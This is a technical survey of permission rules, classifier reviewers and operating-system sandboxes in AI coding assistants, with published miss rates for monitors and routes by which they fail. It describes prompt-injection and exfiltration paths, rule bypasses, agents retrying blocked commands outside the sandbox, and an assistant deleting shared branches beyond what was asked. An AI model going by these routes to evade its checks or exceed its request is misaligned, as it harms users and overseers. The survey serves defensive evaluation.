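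Some programs run other programs. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests and stops them after 30 seconds. Claude Code ignores `timeout` and a few similar wrappers and checks the command inside. The list of wrappers is fixed, and it leaves out tools that run commands in a prepared environment, such as `npx` and `docker exec`. If a user allows every command that starts with one of these tools, the rule allows any program the tool runs. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

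A command's effect can depend on the folder it runs in. Changing to another folder and running `git status` are each harmless alone, but git can run scripts that it finds in a folder's configuration. Claude Code in Manual mode therefore asks for permission when a single line changes to a different folder and then runs git there, even though it would run either command alone without asking.

Commands can also be riskier in combination than alone. Downloading a file and starting an interpreter are both routine, but sending a download straight into an interpreter runs code that nobody has read. A rule about a single program can't describe this combination. OpenHands, an open-source assistant, has fixed checks on the structure of the whole command line, including one for this case.

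Permission rules don't restrict what an approved program does once it is running. If a user forbids Claude Code to read `.env`, the rule covers its file tools and the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`. It doesn't cover a Python script that opens the file itself, because the text of the command may show only the script's name.

As a result, an allow rule tends to permit more commands than its author intended, and a deny rule tends to block fewer. Careful parsing reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them. For limits that must hold however a command is worded, Anthropic points users to the sandbox.

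### Hooks and how they spread

A hook lets users replace text matching with their own test. For example, a script could look up the current branch before a push and refuse the push if that branch is the one customers use. A permission rule can't do that, because the command may not include the branch name.

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code defined 27 hook events, and Liu and colleagues count five that take part in the permission process. The others cover events such as the start of a session or a change to a file.

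Barbaste and colleagues list nine event names that Codex took over from Claude Code: `PreToolUse`, `PermissionRequest`, `PostToolUse`, `PreCompact`, `SessionStart`, `UserPromptSubmit`, `SubagentStart`, `SubagentStop` and `Stop`. They describe a tenth event, `PostCompact`, as having no counterpart in Claude Code, but Liu and colleagues include it in their list for version 2.1.88, so all ten names appear to exist in both products.

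The shared names should make it easier for a company that has written hooks for Claude Code to move to Codex, which can also import Claude Code's sessions and settings. But hooks may behave differently in the two tools even where the names match. In Claude Code, a hook's approval doesn't cancel an ask rule, and a team that depends on this should test it in Codex before reusing its scripts.

Other products have the same mechanism under different names. Mistral Vibe's `before_tool` hook can block or rewrite a tool call, and Vibe runs its permission checks afterwards, so they apply to the rewritten version. OpenHands can load plugins in Claude Code's format, including their hooks. Pi, a deliberately small assistant, has no built-in permission prompts, but an extension can intercept each tool call and block it. Pi comes with an example extension of about 80 lines that prompts the user about a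 few dangerous commands.

Hooks are also programs, so they carry their own risk. In Claude Code, hooks that run shell commands run them outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. If a project supplies the hook, the protection depends on whether the project is trustworthy.

### Defaults, subagents and unattended runs

Many users never write a rule, so the defaults matter most to them, and these vary widely. Pi's built-in tools run every command with the user's own access. OpenCode allows everything inside the project, except that it asks before reading `.env` files or continuing when the model seems stuck in a loop. It also asks before touching folders outside the project, but it has no list of dangerous commands. Barbaste and colleagues call this the inverse of Codex's approach, though they also found a second permission engine in OpenCode's code that denies by default.

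In its default mode, Gemini CLI requires user approval for each tool call. Mistral Vibe allows simple read-only commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep` without approval. Claude Code has a longer list of such commands and runs them without a prompt in every mode, with some exceptions.

For the rest, Claude Code's behaviour depends on the version. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on all plans start in auto mode by default, so on a new installation a classifier usually decides whether the `git push` in the example runs. Before that, only Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans had this default. Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-data law still start in Manual mode.

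In headless mode, as on a build server, nobody can answer a permission prompt, so the harness has to refuse the call, approve it or leave the decision to other code. OpenCode rejects anything that would need an answer. From version 2.1.302, Claude Code starts headless runs in Manual mode and denies every call that needs approval, unless a rule or hook has approved it. Before that version, some headless runs could start in auto mode if they didn't fetch feature flags. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that developers who build Claude Code into their own software can also supply a function that answers in the user's place.

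Google's Gemini CLI has a `YOLO` mode that approves every action and is meant for build servers and scripts. A job in this mode won't stop because a harmless command wasn't on an approved list, but the permission check no longer limits what a prompt injection can do. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is a better fit for a job whose commands are known in advance, because it runs what the user has approved and refuses the rest.

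Coding assistants differ in how they set a subagent's permissions. In Codex, a subagent inherits its parent's sandbox and command rules. Hermes gives a subagent only tools that its parent also has, except for six that it removes, including the ones for starting further subagents and writing to memory. Mistral Vibe allows only one profile, `explore`, to run as a subagent, which prevents an agent from handing work to a subagent with more access.

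In OpenCode, a subagent inherits its parent's denials and rules about outside folders, so it can't do what its parent was forbidden to do. It doesn't inherit the parent's other permissions, including ask rules. Whether it asks for approval therefore depends on its own rules and the user's general configuration.

Claude Code's subagents use the session's permission rules, and sometimes its mode as well. Soldani explains that if the parent is in `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions`, the subagent runs in that mode too, even if its own definition names a stricter one. A reviewer subagent set to `plan` will therefore not be read-only in an `auto` session. Leaving the editing and shell tools out of the reviewer's definition is more reliable, because the model can't call a tool it doesn't have.

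## When a second model reviews the command

If no permission rule settles a call, the tool traditionally asks the user. Users approve 97% of these prompts, or 93% by the earlier count in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenHands can now have a language model assess the call first.

### Why the user's approval wasn't enough

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic has better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request. The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a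 session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer with a real database to lose might be more careful. The low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as well, because they were the same throughout.

Many users were avoiding permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. By June 2026, nearly half of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

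Fixed rules aren't enough, because the same command may be right after one request and wrong after another. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A deny rule would stop the deletion, but it would also stop it when a user had asked for the shared branches to be deleted.

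### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In auto mode, most calls never reach the classifier. Deny rules and explicit ask rules apply first, according to Anthropic. Claude Code then lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and calls that match the user's narrower allow rules. It suspends allow rules that would let arbitrary code run, because they would exempt the riskiest commands from review. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, on the reasoning that the user can inspect them through version control. The classifier reviews most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests, calls to MCP servers and file changes outside the project.

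In the design Anthropic first described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Claude Code removes the assistant's prose, so the assistant can't argue for its own command by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, where prompt injections usually arrive. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords elsewhere and the assistant follows it, the classifier receives the resulting command but not the file, and the user's messages contain no such request.

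Without the tool results, the classifier can't check whether an assistant trying to cancel job "abc123" looked up that name or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the assistant's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given tool calls alone, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

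The judgement has two stages. The first model call is instructed to err on the side of blocking and produces a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, a second call receives the same input and reasons before deciding. The prompt contains more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as disabling logs or sending data to a service the user never named. It also has a few exceptions, such as installing packages the project already lists. Anything the assistant chose on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user has approved it. The reviewing model would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the deletion is hard to reverse.

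The prompt also defines which places count as trusted. According to Anthropic, the defaults are the working folder and the remote repositories configured for it when the session began. If the assistant adds a remote during the session, the classifier treats it as external, so the assistant can't make a destination trusted by adding it. Organisations can add their own repositories, storage and domains to the trusted list.

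After a block, the model receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. In headless mode, the original design ended the process at that point.

Subagents need extra review because the main assistant writes their instructions, which the classifier would mistake for a user's request. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the assistant delegates the task and again when the subagent returns its results. If the second check finds a problem, Claude Code only adds a warning to the results. A separate scan checks tool results for prompt injections and also responds by warning the main model.

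Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. It now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before a push, it receives a check on whether the destination is public. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside, have also become "hard denies", which the classifier should block even if the user asked for them.

### What the exposed source shows about the classifier

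Liu and colleagues found the classifier of version 2.1.88 in a file called `yoloClassifier.ts`. It combines a base prompt with one of two permissions templates, one for Anthropic staff and one for everyone else. A separate classifier for shell commands has its own feature flag. It starts early and can approve a command without asking the user if it returns a high-confidence answer in time.

Newer versions can instead have the vendor's server review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. The client's code would then show how it handles a verdict, but probably not the full prompt that produced it. Users can still print the default rules with `claude auto-mode defaults`.

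According to the documentation, if the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests, by default to Claude Sonnet 5. If the server should have reviewed an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. An outage can therefore stop work, but it shouldn't let an unreviewed command through.

### Guardian, Hermes and OpenHands

In the April edition of Barbaste and colleagues' study, Codex had no model reviewer. By July it had one called Guardian, which reviews commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. Codex starts a separate session and gives it a compact reconstruction of the conversation, the exact planned action and a policy prompt. How well this protects against a persuasive assistant depends on how much of the assistant's prose the reconstruction keeps, which anyone can check in the public code.

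Guardian must answer in a strict JSON format, which a program can read without interpretation. Codex refuses the command if Guardian replies in ordinary prose or if the review times out. A circuit breaker limits repeated rejections within one turn, presumably to stop the assistant from endlessly proposing variations of a blocked command.

Hermes has a much smaller, optional reviewer. It makes one call to an auxiliary model and accepts one of three answers: APPROVE, DENY or ESCALATE. The reply is limited to 16 tokens (roughly a dozen words), so the model has no room to write out its reasoning, but it can answer ESCALATE instead of guessing. Liu and colleagues describe a similar third outcome, a request for manual approval, in Claude Code's March source. When Hermes runs commands in a container, it skips its dangerous-command checks unless the container can access a folder on the host machine.

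OpenHands can use the agent itself as the reviewer. Each tool call has a `security_risk` field, which the system prompt instructs the model to fill in with LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or UNKNOWN. This needs no extra model call, and the agent has the whole context, including the results that Claude Code withholds from its classifier. But the same model chooses the action and rates it. If an injection has led the model to treat a command as a routine part of the task, it will probably rate the command LOW.

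OpenHands can compensate by adding other reviewers, including its own fixed checks and an external service from the security company Gray Swan. It then uses the most severe rating and counts a reviewer that breaks as HIGH. A separate policy sets whether OpenHands asks the user for confirmation always, never or only for risky actions. Under the "never" policy, it doesn't ask even when the rating is HIGH.

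### How often the reviewer is wrong

A false negative is a dangerous action that the reviewer lets through, and a false positive is a harmless one that it blocks. Most published figures are for Claude Code. Anthropic produced several of them and brought in Apollo Research, a UK safety company, to attack the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation.

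| Test | Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real actions beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic: commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Apollo Research: synthetic attacks, after improvements | Not given | 7% | – |
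| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks, all changes | 253 | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks, reviewed calls only | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Anthropic's first stage, used alone, blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the actions that went beyond a request. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Auto mode was meant to reduce interruptions, so the choice is understandable, but it lets more dangerous actions run.

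The 17% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force push.

Ji and colleagues tested this weakness with 128 prompts about operating and deploying software, in which the goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The assistant made 253 changes in response. Of these, 93 were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews, and they account for part of the 81% miss rate. The results for the 160 calls the classifier did review are more troubling. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous calls and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so a block on these tasks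 did not indicate that the action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so their result doesn't mean that auto mode misses 81% of dangerous actions in ordinary use. They attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions. Their results also depend on how they labelled each action, and people may reasonably disagree about what an ambiguous request permits. Neither study measures how often dangerous actions get through in everyday work, which also depends on how often the assistant attempts them.

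Since that April evaluation, Anthropic has given the classifier more context in response to Apollo's attacks, and the miss rate across Apollo's attack sets has fallen from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester experiment because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

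In a test of Codex that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of injection attempts succeeded in Auto-review mode, compared with 19.03% in Full Access mode. Auto-review appears to be the user-facing name for Guardian.

### From research preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an opt-in research preview for Team users. Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that it could still allow risky actions, especially when the user's intent was unclear, and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, and by 12 November, when Soldani checked Anthropic's documentation, it was the default on every plan.

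The March source couldn't have shown this change, and its fixed list of externally visible permission modes doesn't even include `auto`.

The new default also applies to people the feature was not designed for. In its engineering post, Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for users who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Asking is often the best response to an ambiguous request, and the classifier performed worst on such requests in Ji and colleagues' test.

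Users who had already chosen another default keep it, although Claude Code may prompt them once about switching. Anyone can change modes during a session with Shift+Tab, and a company can remove auto mode for all its developers with the managed setting `disableAutoMode`. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its servers, and new sessions that would have used it then start in Manual mode.

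## What the sandboxes enclose

Permission rules and model reviewers check a command before it starts, and a sandbox limits what it can do while it runs. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox by default. Under this setting, called `workspace-write`, a command can read files almost anywhere, write only in the workspace, and use the internet only if the user allows it (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*).

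The workspace is the folder where the user started Codex, plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three subfolders that stay read-only: `.git`, which holds the project's history and git's settings, and `.codex` and `.agents`, which can hold configuration for the assistant. If a command could write to these folders, it might add something that git or Codex would later run outside the sandbox. An ordinary `git commit` also writes to `.git`, so it can't finish inside the sandbox.

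Users can also choose `read-only`, which blocks all writes, or `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) lists another setting, `external-sandbox`, for build servers where a container already isolates the whole job.

### Linux: Bubblewrap

On Linux, Codex uses Bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with a restricted view of the computer. Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a process its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the file system or the network. If a developer called Ana runs the tests of a project called `shop`, a simplified version of the call looks like this:

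```
bwrap --ro-bind / /
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop
      --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net
      --proc /proc
      npm test
```

Bubblewrap applies the file arguments in order. It makes the whole disk visible but read-only, then makes the project folder writable, then makes `.git` inside it read-only again. If the tests try to overwrite a file elsewhere in Ana's home folder, the kernel returns an error, as it would for a file on a read-only disk.

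`--unshare-net` gives the command its own network with no outside connection, so a download fails however the program attempts it. `--unshare-pid` hides the computer's other processes. Codex also sets a kernel flag that stops the command from gaining privileges through programs such as `sudo`, and adds a seccomp filter, which blocks certain networking requests to the kernel. Any program the tests start has the same limits.

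The code sometimes protects more than the user documentation describes. OpenAI's documentation describes `.codex` as protected when it already exists as a directory. In the April 2026 version of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex also prevents a command from creating a protected directory that doesn't exist yet, by mounting the empty device `/dev/null` in its place.

Codex used to rely on Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to parts of the file system. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI made Bubblewrap the default in *codex-linux-sandbox*. Users can still select Landlock as a fallback, but only for policies that Codex's older settings could express. A writable project that contains an unreadable folder, for example, still needs Bubblewrap.

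### macOS: Seatbelt

On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. The Chromium browser project, which also uses Seatbelt, describes a Seatbelt policy as a declarative program that sets which resources a process and its children may use. Codex generates a policy for the chosen setting and passes it to Apple's `sandbox-exec` along with the command. The command works with the real disk and network, and macOS checks its requests against the policy.

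On macOS, Codex runs only the copy of `sandbox-exec` in `/usr/bin`. According to a comment in Zerobox, a package that appears to reuse Codex's Seatbelt code, this is because an attacker might place a fake version in another folder that the system searches for programs. Codex is a little less strict on Linux, where it uses the first copy of Bubblewrap it finds outside the current folder, or a bundled copy if there is none. Skipping the current folder keeps a project from supplying its own copy.

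### Windows: restricted tokens

Windows had no ready-made equivalent, and in September 2025 Codex still had no sandbox there. Users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

OpenAI considered and rejected three existing Windows features. AppContainer is meant for apps whose access needs are known in advance, while a coding assistant may run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would cut the assistant off from the developer's own files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. Running Codex at a low "integrity level" would have meant opening the project to every other low-trust program on the computer.

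Codex instead uses restricted tokens. A token is the record Windows attaches to a process to identify whose rights it has. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a separate list in the token have permission. OpenAI created an identity called `sandbox-write`, put it on the list and gave it write access to the workspace, except for the three protected subfolders. A write to the developer's personal documents then normally fails because the user has permission but no identity on the list does. The list also includes `Everyone`, so a folder that any user may write to would presumably stay writable.

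The first version tried to block the network without administrator rights. Codex set environment variables that sent the traffic of compliant programs to a dead address, and it placed dummy versions of some network tools ahead of the real ones. Wiesen calls this "only advisory", because a program can ignore the variables and open its own connection. The file limits, by contrast, were a real boundary.

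The redesign, which InfoQ (2026) reported in June, runs commands under one of two local accounts that Codex creates. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`, and no such rule applies to `CodexSandboxOnline`. OpenAI needed the accounts because Windows Firewall can't match a rule to the `sandbox-write` identity, and a rule against a program such as Python would block it for the developer too. Setup requires administrator rights to create the accounts and the rule. The older design remains as a fallback, with weaker network isolation.

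| Codex by default | Linux | macOS | Windows, current design |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | Nearly the whole disk, mounted read-only | Nearly the whole disk | Close to the user's own access, which Codex grants to the new accounts |
| File writes | Folders that Bubblewrap mounts as writable | Folders that the policy allows | Folders that admit the sandbox identity |
| Network | Isolated network namespace and seccomp filter | Blocked by the policy | Firewall rule against the offline account |
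| Child processes | Same namespaces and filter | Same policy | Same account and restricted token |

None of the three defaults protects secrets from being read. Codex users can fix this with permission profiles, which are in beta and described in OpenAI's *Permissions*. A profile can deny access to the whole disk, then allow the project and the system files that common tools need. It can also deny access to files that match a pattern, such as every `.env` file. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user can limit how deep it searches. A `.env` file below that depth would presumably stay readable.

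When the operating system can't enforce a policy, Codex doesn't run the command, whereas Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if its sandbox can't start.

### What other assistants use

Barbaste and colleagues found one other assistant, Gemini CLI, with sandboxes for all three operating systems. It uses Seatbelt on macOS, restricted tokens on Windows, and Docker, Bubblewrap, gVisor or LXC on Linux. Its TOML policy files set the readable paths, writable paths and reachable hosts for each approval mode, so a planning session can run under tighter limits than an editing session.

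Before each command, Gemini CLI also removes environment variables that look like credentials. Limits on file access wouldn't protect these secrets, because a command can inherit them from the harness without opening a file. Gemini CLI checks for names that contain words such as `TOKEN` or `SECRET` and for values that look like GitHub tokens, so a password stored under an unusual name could get through.

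Claude Code's sandbox is optional. It uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime, an open-source research preview that can also enclose other programs. The runtime relies on Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows. Soldani says it doesn't support native Windows.

A sandboxed command in Claude Code reaches the network through a proxy, a program that forwards requests only to allowed hosts. Anthropic notes that the proxy checks the requested hostname but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish an ordinary download from an upload of stolen data. Stolen data can therefore leave through an allowed host. Willison (2026), summarising Anthropic's overview of its sandboxes, mentions that the company had missed such a route through its own API's files service.

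Codex has a similar proxy, but users must turn it on separately. If they allow network access without it, commands can connect to any host. With the proxy on, the Linux version keeps the command in its isolated network and adds a bridge to the proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy settings has no other route.

OpenHands can run commands in a Docker or Apptainer container or on a remote machine. A command in a container uses the container's files instead of the developer's disk, so it can't read login keys in the developer's home folder unless someone has shared that folder. By default, this protects secrets better than a sandbox that exposes the whole disk and relies on blocking network access.

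Hermes, OpenCode and Pi have no built-in operating-system sandbox. Hermes can run commands in a container or on another machine through one of six "backends", but its local backend runs them directly on the computer. It focuses more on scanning text for prompt injections. OpenCode relies on permission rules, and the word "sandbox" in its code refers to separate working copies of a git project. It also takes snapshots that can restore the project's files after a bad edit, but they can't undo other effects of a command, such as sending a password to another machine.

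In April, the two largest programs that Barbaste and colleagues studied were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems, and the researchers asked whether size explained this. In their July edition, they conclude that it doesn't and that building a sandbox is a choice, because Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither has a sandbox of its own.

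### One install script under three settings

Suppose a developer asks for a date library and the model proposes `npm install` with the library's name. npm downloads the package and runs any install script it contains, and that script can do anything a program can. In this example, an attacker has added code to the script that looks for login keys and tries to send them off the machine.

| The script can | Codex, `workspace-write` | Claude Code, sandbox on | Claude Code, sandbox off |
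|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Almost any file the user can | Almost any file the user can, unless settings deny it | Any file the user can |
| Write | Project and temporary folders, except protected subfolders | Project folder and others that the settings allow | Any file the user can |
| Reach | No outside host | Allowed hosts | Any host |

With Codex's defaults, the script probably never runs, because npm can't download the package. Codex then asks the user to approve network access. OpenAI says permission profiles don't govern approved escalations, so an approved install may run with far more access than the table shows. Approving what looks like a routine request to install a library can remove the protection just as npm downloads the untrusted code.

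The developer could instead allow network access for the whole session. The limits on writing would remain, but without the proxy the script could read the keys and send them anywhere. It is safer to download the package with install scripts turned off and then run the scripts inside the sandbox with no network. Some scripts would fail because they download further files, so network isolation reduces the number of tasks the assistant can complete.

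Codex's cloud version similarly separates the two steps. It installs dependencies in a setup phase with network access, then runs the assistant offline by default. OpenAI removes the user's secrets before the assistant starts, but they are available during setup, so a malicious install script could access both the secrets and the network.

In Claude Code with the sandbox on, the developer has to allow the package registry before the download can work. The script can then read the keys by default, but it can send data only to allowed hosts. Soldani describes settings that let a user make credential files unreadable inside the sandbox and remove chosen environment variables before each command. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder for a secret, which the proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to approved hosts.

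If the install fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The retry normally needs approval under the permission mode, but a matching allow rule lets it run without a prompt. A developer who once allowed `Bash(npm install *)` to avoid interruptions might therefore not be asked before the install runs outside the sandbox. The rule was harmless while the install stayed in the sandbox, but outside it, the rule lets the script run with full access.

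With the sandbox off, once the command passes the permission check, npm runs the script with the developer's full access, and nothing in Claude Code limits it. In auto mode, the classifier might block the install of an unfamiliar package, but it checks only the proposed command.

A script that stays inside a sandbox can still cause harm later by changing the project's build files, which the developer may then run in an ordinary terminal. OpenAI warns about this and advises treating writes to scripts and build steps as sensitive.

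### What runs outside the boundary

In both products, the sandbox encloses shell commands, and several other parts of the assistant remain outside.

| Part | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | Runs with the user's access | Runs with the user's access |
| Built-in file and web tools | Outside, under permission rules | Web search has a separate setting |
| Local MCP servers | Outside, with the user's full access | Outside, under their own controls |
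| Hooks | Outside, with the user's full access | Not mentioned in OpenAI's list of exceptions |
| Approved exceptions | Excluded commands and retries | Approved escalations |

For Claude Code, this comes from Anthropic's documentation, which is a better guide to current behaviour than the March source. The documentation also lists helper commands, such as the one that fills the status line, and the language servers that supply information about code. Soldani adds mods and most commands that a user types at the `!` prompt.

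The Codex documentation matches Bolin's account that MCP servers must protect themselves. It also lists tools that control a browser or the whole computer, and connections to outside apps. The list doesn't include hooks, so a team that relies on them should check how the public code starts them.

Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands but not the built-in file tools, an exception that is easy to overlook. If a user adds `.env` to the sandbox's `denyRead` list, a shell command can't open the file, but the Read tool still can, so the user also needs a permission rule. Similarly, the list of allowed domains limits sandboxed commands but not the WebFetch tool.

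A user can avoid keeping two lists by putting the whole assistant inside one boundary. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code in the sandbox runtime or a container, which also encloses the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. The assistant's login then has to be inside too. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials. OpenAI's example container therefore includes a firewall and Bubblewrap, which lets Codex keep its inner sandbox where the container allows it.

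### Research code the assistant must not read

Some useful rules can't be expressed even with both layers. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a fluid-flow simulation program at the University of Iowa. Claude Code edits the program, builds it and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Files like those Roy wanted to protect can contain a research group's unpublished models, or models whose licenses forbid sharing. The compiler has to read the protected files to build the program, but the assistant must not, because whatever it reads becomes part of a conversation that leaves the machine.

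Roy listed fifteen ways the protected text could reach the assistant and checked each against four controls: the container, the permission rules, the sandbox and the instruction file.

| What would refuse the read | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The container blocked none of the routes, because the protected files had to be inside it. The instruction file contained the full rule but did not enforce it. Permission rules missed the seven routes that only the sandbox blocked, because the command text did not contain both a listed program and a protected path. The sandbox did not cover the built-in file-reading tool.

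Neither control covered reads by an MCP server, a hook or a build script that the rules allowed. They also didn't cover the project's version history, which stores the protected text under another name. The last gap was the compiler, which can print a source file instead of compiling it. This gap is the hardest to close because the compiler must read source files to build the project.

Roy inferred most of the classification from the configuration and Anthropic's documentation. He tried only two direct ways of reading a file, using decoys, and Claude Code refused both. He made all the judgements himself, and they cover only one installation. The counts show where the controls apply, but they don't measure how often a real attempt would succeed.

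Roy's records also show how much work a list of forbidden commands can take. Over five weeks the list grew from 14 rules to 586, although it protected the same two paths throughout, a folder and a file. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added 30 rules but no new names, because 15 commands had been blocked for the folder but not for the file. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory, so both paths get the same protection.

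In seven weeks of ordinary work, Claude Code refused 64 shell commands. Roy attributed 28 refusals to limits on where the assistant could work and 26 to a rule against destructive commands. Five were deliberate tests, four concerned a protected target, and one fitted no category. In 54 cases, the assistant had joined several commands on one line, and Claude Code refused the whole line although only one command matched a rule. For example, it refused to rebuild a program because the same line would also have deleted an old build folder. The log doesn't include refusals by the built-in file tools, so it can't show how often the assistant tried to read protected files that way.

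Roy concludes that none of the enforced controls can identify which program is reading a file. A sandbox can contain an install script because the limits on a process also apply to its children. But the compiler is also a child of the assistant's shell, so the build fails if the sandbox denies the shell and its children a file the build needs. If the user exempts the compiler, the assistant can use the compiler to read the file.

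A partial solution is to keep the files under a separate user account, which runs the build and returns only a filtered result. Compiler errors often quote the faulty line, and removing those quotes protects the code but takes away information the assistant needs to fix it. Roy accepted the leak through error messages and kept the faster arrangement.

### Pi's case against partial sandboxes

Pi's developers deliberately leave out a sandbox. They argue in its security documentation, quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users who want isolation can add an extension based on Anthropic's runtime or a small virtual machine.

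Claude Code gives this argument some support. A user could reasonably expect a file on the `denyRead` list to be unreadable, but the Read tool can open it. Claude Code also runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt by default, so a user who overestimates the sandbox has given up those prompts for less protection than they expected. OpenAI's first network block on Windows could have misled users in the same way, although OpenAI replaced it because programs could easily get around it.

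But the argument is about what users believe, and a sandbox can stop an action whatever they believe. If Codex runs the install script with the network off, the script can't send the keys out, even if the user wrongly thinks the sandbox also covers MCP servers. In Roy's classification, the sandbox was the only control on seven of the fifteen routes, so removing it to avoid confusion would have left all seven open. Pi's wording also applies best to limits inside the assistant's own process, while Codex and Claude Code rely on the operating system to enforce theirs.

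Pi's optional extensions isolate tools individually, so a user who isolates the shell but forgets the file-reading tool has the same gap as in Claude Code.

The argument is a good reason to document exactly what a sandbox leaves out, or to enclose the whole assistant. It justifies having no sandbox only if users run Pi in a container or virtual machine instead. If Pi runs directly on a laptop, the install script can still read the keys and send them anywhere, even if the user understands the risk.

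## What a project folder can do once it is trusted

Hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, and a project can supply both. A developer who downloads a stranger's repository may therefore get programs that the assistant will start. The main protection is folder trust, the user's one-time decision to let a project's configuration take effect. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all have a trust step, but they differ in what they start afterwards and in how much they show the user beforehand.

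### From the trust prompt to the first request

An assistant may read several kinds of project file before the user types anything. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md become part of the prompt. Settings files can change permissions and environment variables, and they or other project files can define MCP servers and hooks. Many assistants also read skills, which are saved instructions for particular tasks. Barbaste and colleagues found that nine of the eleven assistants they studied support skills and eight support MCP.

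Instructions and skills influence the model, but its tool calls still go through the permission checks. MCP servers and start-up hooks are programs that can run before the model has done anything.

Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted. According to unofficial notes on its source code, hosted by Mintlify, it ignores the project's settings and CLAUDE.md until the user accepts. It then loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic says that a project's MCP servers have a separate approval prompt, which some sessions skip.

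Hooks can also run at start-up. Check Point Research point out that anyone who can commit to a repository can add a hook that runs on every collaborator's machine. They tested this with a harmless hook that runs automatically when a session starts. The trust dialog they saw said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which a user could easily take to mean that it would ask again first.

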